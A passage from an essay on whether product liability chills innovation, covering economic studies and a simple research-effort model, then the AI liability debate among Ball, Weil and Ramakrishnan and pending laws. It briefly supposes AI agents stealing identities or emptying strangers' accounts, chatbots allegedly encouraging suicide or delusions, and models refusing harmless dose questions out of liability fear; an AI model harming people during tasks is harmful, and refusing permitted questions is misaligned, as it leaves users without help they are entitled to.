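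Most of the contributors worked from surveys and historical case studies. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, describe them as "far from reaching a consensus", except about the need for better data. Huber and Litan concluded that jury trials, the size of awards, bad publicity and the number of years a product stays open to lawsuits influence the effects of the liability system at least as much as whether courts apply negligence or strict liability.

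### Research spending

Litan also made a simple statistical check, which Galanter reports. He compared research and development spending as a share of sales in all American industries with the share in the four that faced the most federal product liability suits between 1974 and 1986. The share rose substantially across industry during the 1980s, and it more than doubled in the drug industry, where lawsuits were especially common.

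If lawsuits had been reducing research in general, the share spent on research should have fallen, or at least lagged in the drug industry. But drug companies had other reasons to spend more, and an industry's total research budget doesn't show what the money was spent on. A company could double its research spending while abandoning work on contraceptives and vaccines.

Litan found no significant link between the cost of risk and exports either, though he had usable data for only seven industries. He estimated that liability added at most 2 percent, on average, to the cost of American goods and services. He thought its effect on innovation was much less certain and could be much larger.

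Surveys of companies produced conflicting results. When the Conference Board, a business research group, asked chief executives of manufacturing companies about product liability, 47 percent said they had discontinued product lines and 39 percent said they had decided against introducing new products. The Conference Board also surveyed risk managers at 232 large corporations in November 1986, at the height of the insurance crisis. They reported hardly any effect on revenue or market share, and said the most notable effect was that products had become safer and carried clearer instructions.

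Risk managers deal with claims every day, so they probably know better than chief executives what lawsuits cost. But they are less likely to know about products the company abandoned early, so neither survey is conclusive.

Viscusi and his fellow economist Michael Moore had better data. In a study published in 1993, they compared large American manufacturers in many industries between 1980 and 1984, using each company's expected product liability insurance costs and its research spending relative to its size. Where liability costs were low or moderate, companies with higher costs did more research. The relationship reversed only where the costs were very high.

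Liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. A company that has to pay for injuries can save money by designing a safer product, which takes research. But once expected claims exceed the profit on a new product, the company does better not to launch it. Viscusi and Moore found that liability costs were linked mainly to spending on product research rather than research on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if companies were working on safer designs. They concluded that for the great majority of companies, liability encouraged innovation more than it discouraged it.

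This finding is only a correlation, though, and the causation may run partly the other way. Companies that launch many new products need large research budgets and may also attract more lawsuits. The data also stop in 1984, just before insurance became so expensive, and cover only large companies, which can survive a bad verdict more easily than small ones. Even so, this is the best evidence on manufacturers in general, whereas Huber's main examples, whooping cough vaccine and small aircraft, belonged to the small group of products with extreme liability costs. Huber was probably right about those products but wrong to treat them as typical.

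### Why liability can push research either way

The innovation economists Galasso and Luo use a small model to explain how the same liability rule can discourage one invention and encourage another. A company sells an old product, O, and is deciding how hard to work on a new one, N. Each product has an expected profit before liability, b, and a chance of injuring someone, r. Each injury costs the company an expected amount, H, including legal fees, damages, staff time and lost reputation, so the expected profit after liability is b − rH.

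If the company puts in research effort x, it succeeds with probability x and pays a research cost of x²/2. If it fails, it keeps selling the old product. Its expected profit is

x(bN − rN·H) + (1 − x)(bO − rO·H) − x²/2.

A little more effort raises the chance of replacing the old profit with the new one, but each further step costs more than the last. The company stops where the next step would cost as much as it gains:

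x* = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)H.

The first part is the extra profit from the new product. The second part is the saving on liability if the new product is safer, or the added cost if it is more dangerous. Suppose the new product earns 0.6, the old one earns 0.4, and the old one has a 0.1 chance of causing an injury. Doubling the cost of an injury then has opposite effects on a dangerous invention and a safe one:

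| New product's chance of injury | Effort when H = 0.5 | Effort when H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (more dangerous than the old) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 (safer than the old) | 0.225 | 0.25 |

The company gives up on the more dangerous product and works slightly harder on the safer one. If the dangerous product were more profitable, earning 0.9 instead of 0.6, the company would cut its effort only from 0.4 to 0.3 and continue the research. Liability therefore does the most harm to products that were barely worth developing, which fits the Copper-7, since its sales were small.

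Galasso and Luo assume that an injury costs the company the same whichever product caused it. Huber disagreed, arguing that liability falls harder on new products. If H stays at 1 for the old product but rises to 3 for the new one, effort on the safer product in the table falls from 0.25 to 0.15, even though the new product injures half as many people. The disagreement therefore depends on whether courts treat new products more harshly, which can't be determined from the model.

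The model also includes only the company's profit, not the benefits to everyone else. A whooping cough vaccine protects babies who are too young to receive it by making the disease rarer around them, but their parents pay the manufacturer nothing for this protection. A company may drop such a product because liability exceeds its profit, even when the public benefit is many times larger. For such products, Huber's worry is more justified than the formula suggests.

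### Two studies of medical patents

In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo tested these ideas on medical technology by looking at American states that capped what patients could win in malpractice suits for pain and suffering and other noneconomic harm. Using data for 1985 to 2005, they found that caps were associated with about 15 percent fewer medical device patents. The caps protected doctors, while the inventors were companies that make medical devices.

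They attribute this to demand from doctors. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to buy a better monitor or a more reliable diagnostic device. When a cap on damages reduces that fear, doctors want such equipment less, and companies invent less of it.

Comparisons like this are risky because states that limit lawsuits may differ from other states in other ways. An earlier study by Thomas Campbell and colleagues (1995) linked liability limits to higher productivity and employment in some industries, but many of the states with new limits were in the fast-growing Sunbelt and might have done well anyway. Galasso and Luo's result is harder to attribute to such differences, because patents fell most in the fields where patients were most likely to sue. However, the 15 percent figure probably overstates the loss, since the caps did not seem to affect the most important patents.

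Their second study, from 2018, supports Huber. Vitek was a leading manufacturer of jaw implants, which the FDA had approved and surgeons considered safe. Widespread problems appeared in the late 1980s, and the many lawsuits that followed bankrupted Vitek in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material for the implants and had far more money. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material. It won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

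In response, many other suppliers stopped selling materials to companies that made permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, whose suppliers did not face the same threat of being sued. They left out the types of implant involved in the lawsuits so that a loss of faith in those products would not distort the result. The two groups grew in parallel before 1990, but implant patents then fell substantially behind, and the gap widened over the next five years.

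This is better evidence of a chilling effect than anything in the case histories, because the comparison group shows roughly what would have happened without the lawsuits. It also shows that the harm can reach companies nobody has sued, since a manufacturer with a good heart valve could not build it without a supplier. DuPont never lost, so the damage came from the expense of defending itself. A more lenient standard of liability would have helped only if it had ended the cases sooner.

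Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It exempts companies that supply implant materials from liability, provided they take no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants. Patients can still sue the manufacturer, so the act is much narrower than an exemption for the whole industry. Galasso and Luo's main comparison ends a few years before the act, so it cannot show whether the research recovered.

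### What patents and research budgets miss

Patents and research spending are convenient measures because companies record them every year, but Huber was mostly concerned with whether people could buy useful products. When Searle stopped selling the Copper-7, no patent disappeared. Monsanto had already developed its asbestos substitute when it decided not to sell it, so the invention would count as a success by either measure.

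Research spending and patents are also imperfect measures of safety. A clearer label or a machine guard may prevent many injuries without earning a patent. Some research that lawsuits encourage may do little for safety, such as tests a company runs mainly to have evidence for a jury.

Patent counts alone can miss a policy's effect on research. If Finkelstein had counted only patents in her vaccine study, she would have missed the rise in clinical trials and concluded that the 1986 act and the other two policies had no effect.

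## How Huber's thesis is used in the debate on AI liability

Many people argue that lawsuits will hold back AI, but few of them mention Huber. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy about chatbots that libel people argues that OpenAI can afford the best lawyers and the occasional verdict, but a start-up might not be able to, so it might never enter the market. This prediction about incentives doesn't depend on what happened in the 1980s.

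The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, credits Huber with the idea that American courts impose a "litigation tax" on society, and uses it to oppose state AI liability bills. Galasso and Luo cite him for the view that liability chills innovation, though their own evidence was mixed. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes the fullest argument in two essays on liability published in February 2025.

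### Ball's argument from history

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball tells the story much as Huber did, with Prosser, Traynor and Calabresi among the leading reformers. They expected companies that had to pay for injuries to invest in safety and buy insurance, which Ball calls a "race to the top". He says this was followed by a shortage of vaccines, soaring malpractice premiums and swimming pools without diving boards. Borrowing Huber's image, he describes the system as a casino, where a few plaintiffs win large sums and most injured people get nothing.

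Ball thinks that people who now want AI developers to be liable reason the same way. They argue that the market won't make AI safe enough and that regulators can't keep up, so liability has to provide the incentive, and insurance will help companies bear the cost. Ball writes that "we have tried this before" and that "we failed then."

This works as a warning only if the earlier reform failed, and Ball's case that it did is open to the objection Sykes made to Huber. Ball describes the costs at length but says little about the benefits, except that the evidence on lives saved is mixed. Neither essay mentions Viscusi and Moore's finding that liability was associated with more research at most large manufacturers. Ball lists technologies that flourished with some protection from lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. But he would also need to show that unprotected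 technologies did worse, and The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the makers of driverless cars have no immunity.

Ball also corrected his earlier claim that manufacturers are strictly liable for design defects. A week after making it, he explained in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that the Third Restatement had moved design cases to a test more like negligence. The correction matters for AI because copies of a model are identical, so if a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the flaw is probably in the design and not in one faulty unit. Calling a model a product would therefore expose its developer mostly to something like negligence in states that follow the Third Restatement, though Clune's count shows that not every state does.

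Software has so far largely escaped tort law because most tort cases involve physical harm, nobody has settled what careful programming consists of, and users accept contracts that disclaim all responsibility. Ball doubts that this protection will last for AI, because judges can extend tort law without a new statute. He also isn't sure that it should last for AI, although he would keep it for ordinary software.

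He suggests several alternatives. Developers could accept a regulator like the FDA in exchange for a safe harbor or firm limits on liability. Or a standards body could publish best practices, and any company that followed them would be safe from lawsuits. A company that preferred its own methods could still sell its product and rely on insurance.

Ball's most unusual idea is to have AI systems negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use. A developer might offer a florist generous compensation for an AI agent's mistakes but offer a hospital much less, because the hospital's risks are greater. In return for taking part, the developer would get protection from tort claims.

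Ball's proposal is very close to Huber's remedy of replacing lawsuits with insurance. It may be more practical than Huber's because an AI system could cheaply tailor the terms to each customer, which would meet one of Sykes's objections. His other objection would still apply, since the cause of an injury may be no clearer with AI than with drugs.

### The injured stranger

Two readers, identified only as Cullen and Gabe, objected in the comments on Hyperdimensional that Ball had mostly discussed developers and their customers rather than third parties. They appear to be Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor. Huber's proposed return to contract had the same gap. If a company's AI agent empties the bank account of someone who has never dealt with the company or the developer, only a statute could take away that person's right to sue.

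O'Keefe argued that somebody has to bear the loss, and that if the law bars the suit, the victim does, even when the developer was careless and the victim could have done nothing to prevent it. He also thought that Ball's safe harbor for industry standards would protect developers more than current law does. A company can already tell the jury that it followed industry practice, but the jury may decide that the practice was too lax. Under Ball's proposal, compliance with the standard could be conclusive, even if the industry had written it.

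Weil was willing to let contract law handle harm to users. He was concerned about strangers whom an AI system injures in a way its user could not have foreseen, and about criminals who use AI to hurt people and cannot pay damages.

Ball replied that AI safety advocates were obsessed with third parties and that such injuries would probably be fairly rare. His contracts could also promise compensation to bystanders. That is a reasonable partial answer, but a bystander who thought the promised sum too low would have no say in it. In another reply Ball went further and proposed "limiting or eliminating most tort liability for AI foundation model developers". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many different tasks.)

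Ball also doubts that liability deters catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about extremely unlikely disasters. So he believes that liability is strong enough to drive useful products off the market but too weak to make companies prepare for catastrophes. Both could be true, since ordinary lawsuits are frequent and catastrophes are not. But in that case, liability for catastrophes alone should hardly slow AI down. Ball answers that lawyers would stretch the definition of a catastrophe until it covered ordinary accidents.

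### Weil's case for strict liability

American law makes people strictly liable for a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way. He thinks courts consider too little in negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, Weil expects courts in negligence cases to ask whether AI developers used the standard safety techniques, even though those may not be good enough.

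Under the Third Restatement, an abnormally dangerous activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks training advanced models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, and expects the dispute to be about the risk.

Strict liability alone can't make a company bear the full cost of a disaster that bankrupts it. Weil would therefore add punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can award $1 billion in damages for each, and the company will face the full expected cost. If there are only 10, the damages for each would have to be $100 billion, which the company can't pay. Weil accepts that his scheme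 fails if near misses are rare, and that regulatory approval might then be necessary.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) answers Huber's followers that worries about a chilling effect are "overstated". He argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers can pay for the harm it does and still make money. Liability would stop them only where the expected harm came close to the benefits, and he thinks they should be cautious there anyway.

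### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

This answer assumes that the developer receives most of the benefits. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that it often won't. Suppose that each year a medical chatbot earns its developer $10 million, is worth $50 million to patients beyond what they pay, and does $20 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society is $40 million a year better off with the chatbot. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the harm, so it loses $10 million a year and withdraws the chatbot. Under negligence, it doesn't pay for those injuries, so it keeps the chatbot running.

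Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, uses vaccines as an example of useful products that liability has probably driven off the market, citing the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom. His argument is more precise than Huber's because it identifies which products strict liability is most likely to damage, namely those that do a lot of good for people who don't pay the manufacturer for it.

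Weil's solution is for the government to subsidize AI that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's decisions about particular answers. If a developer has to pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a medicine, it has a reason to make its model refuse to answer questions about those doses, even if it receives a large subsidy.

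He also thinks that strict liability gives weaker incentives than negligence when a company could go bankrupt. For example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model. Each has a 1 percent chance of disaster, but one disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, and so save the company.

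The two scholars disagree most about what a jury may consider. Weil thinks negligence law can't cover the decision whether to release a model. Ramakrishnan says it can, pointing to a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. He has found no AI developer that claimed in its defense that nobody could have prevented its model's behavior. OpenAI, for instance, has defended itself in one suicide case by saying that it tested the model thoroughly. If judges let juries consider whether a company should have released a model, much of Weil's case against negligence no longer holds.

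Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove in extreme cases. If a chatbot urged a teenager to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that fact alone. He doesn't think liability is enough, because a company that looks for dangers in its product creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Car executives worried about improving their designs for a similar reason. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check models before anyone is hurt.

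Other scholars reject a single rule for all AI. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), propose negligence for some uses and strict liability, product liability or special legislation for others. Nobody can fully explain why a neural network produced a particular answer, but Abraham and Sharkey argue that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a court can judge whether a company acted reasonably or its design was defective without that explanation. Henderson, in *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), also opposes applying strict liability to everything that uses AI, because an AI treadmill is far less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. He would leave potential catastrophes to field-specific legislation.

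### How closely AI resembles vaccines and small planes

Huber's examples mostly involved people who had used the product, and so do most of the current lawsuits over chatbots. His contractual remedy could in principle apply to those users, although many of them were teenagers, whom American law generally allows to back out of contracts. But a suit filed against OpenAI in December 2025 concerns a man who killed his mother after a chatbot allegedly encouraged his delusions about her. She had taken no part in those conversations. Cyberattacks and fraud by AI agents would also mainly hurt people who hadn't used the product, and Huber's history is much less useful for such cases.

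Switching from strict liability to negligence would not remove all of the danger Huber described, because even winning in court can be ruinously expensive, as DuPont found. Ramakrishnan recognizes this problem and suggests judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early. Early dismissal could matter more to companies worried about legal bills than which standard the jury eventually applies.

The aviation precedent fits AI badly in one respect, because planes stay in use for decades while AI developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 4 in May 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also change or withdraw it, which Cessna could not do with a plane it had sold. AI developers should therefore face claims over old products for a much shorter time than planemakers do. The exceptions are open-weight models,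 because anyone can download and keep a copy, and robots and other machines with AI inside them.

A disadvantage of rapid replacement is that a model may be obsolete before insurers know how often it causes accidents. Galasso and Luo warn that insurance for a new AI technology may be poorly developed or not exist. Huber's account of why new products are hard to insure therefore applies rather well to AI.

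In Galasso and Luo's model, liability mainly threatens products that promise little extra profit. Large technology companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to a news report that Ramakrishnan cites, so they are unlikely to abandon it over legal bills like those that made Searle give up the Copper-7.

Developers might well abandon particular uses of AI. A company could stop offering mental health advice to the public and sell the same model to businesses, where it faces fewer lawsuits. Small developers are also more exposed than large ones. Galasso and Luo suggest that suppliers of AI components could, like DuPont, face claims far larger than their revenue from the product. A developer that sells a hospital cheap access to a model might be in this position, though it has much more control over how the model behaves than DuPont had over a jaw implant. Any chilling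 effect will probably appear in products like these and hardly show in total spending on AI.

The safety lesson from aviation is also of limited use for AI. Pilots took more care once they could no longer sue over old planes, but the more an AI system does by itself, the less its user can do to prevent an accident. Galasso and Luo therefore expect responsibility to shift toward producers. They would keep some liability on users while the technology still needs human supervision, so that surgeons, for example, have a reason to train properly on surgical robots.

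The comparison with Huber's liability crisis fails for AI catastrophes. Huber worried that companies would have to pay too much, but a company whose model causes $1 trillion of damage will pay only a small part of it. Nuclear power is a closer precedent, since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of nuclear plants. Ball thinks a collective insurance scheme of this sort might eventually suit AI. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but does little to prevent accidents.

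### The law at the end of 2026

In a discussion under the first essay on Hyperdimensional, Ball said that strict product liability exists only in the United States. A reader pointed to Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, and Ball replied that he didn't know that law but doubted it was as broad as the American one. The reader was right, because the British act makes producers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. It implemented a 1985 European directive that set the same rule for the whole European Community.

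Ball may still be right that American liability is broader in practice, as Tillinghast's international comparison suggests. But if Europe has strict product liability without America's volume of lawsuits, strict liability can't fully explain what Huber described. Juries, large awards and the way Americans pay their lawyers probably matter too. This agrees with Huber and Litan's 1991 conclusion.

In 2024, the EU extended its rule to software by adopting a revised Product Liability Directive that counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. The directive exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the case is so technical that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it.

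Ball wrote that the European rules don't cover AI, but he seems to have been thinking of the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that would have made it easier for victims to get evidence from AI companies. The EU confirmed the proposal's withdrawal in October 2025, according to the website AI Standard of Care.

American law is less settled. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four others, so the Florida case won't reach a verdict.

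California has passed one law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and another that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Weil helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island. Under that bill, if a user told an AI agent to start a profitable business and it began stealing people's identities, which the user could not have foreseen, the victims could sue the model's developer without proving carelessness.

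The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under rules based on product liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would instead shield developers from suits over mistakes that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and what it can't do. The professionals would remain responsible for their own advice.

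The RISE Act requires much less in return for protection from liability than the 1986 vaccine act does, because it has no compensation fund and requires disclosure rather than a regulator's approval. It might still preserve some pressure for safety. Doctors whose patients could sue them over a chatbot's mistake would have a good reason to choose a reliable chatbot, just as fear of malpractice suits seems to have raised demand for better medical devices.

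*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers an arrangement closer to the vaccine act. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" is protection from liability for developers that accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems, and the "net" is a no-fault scheme that would compensate people quickly without deciding who was to blame. The group wants researchers to study how to combine the three.
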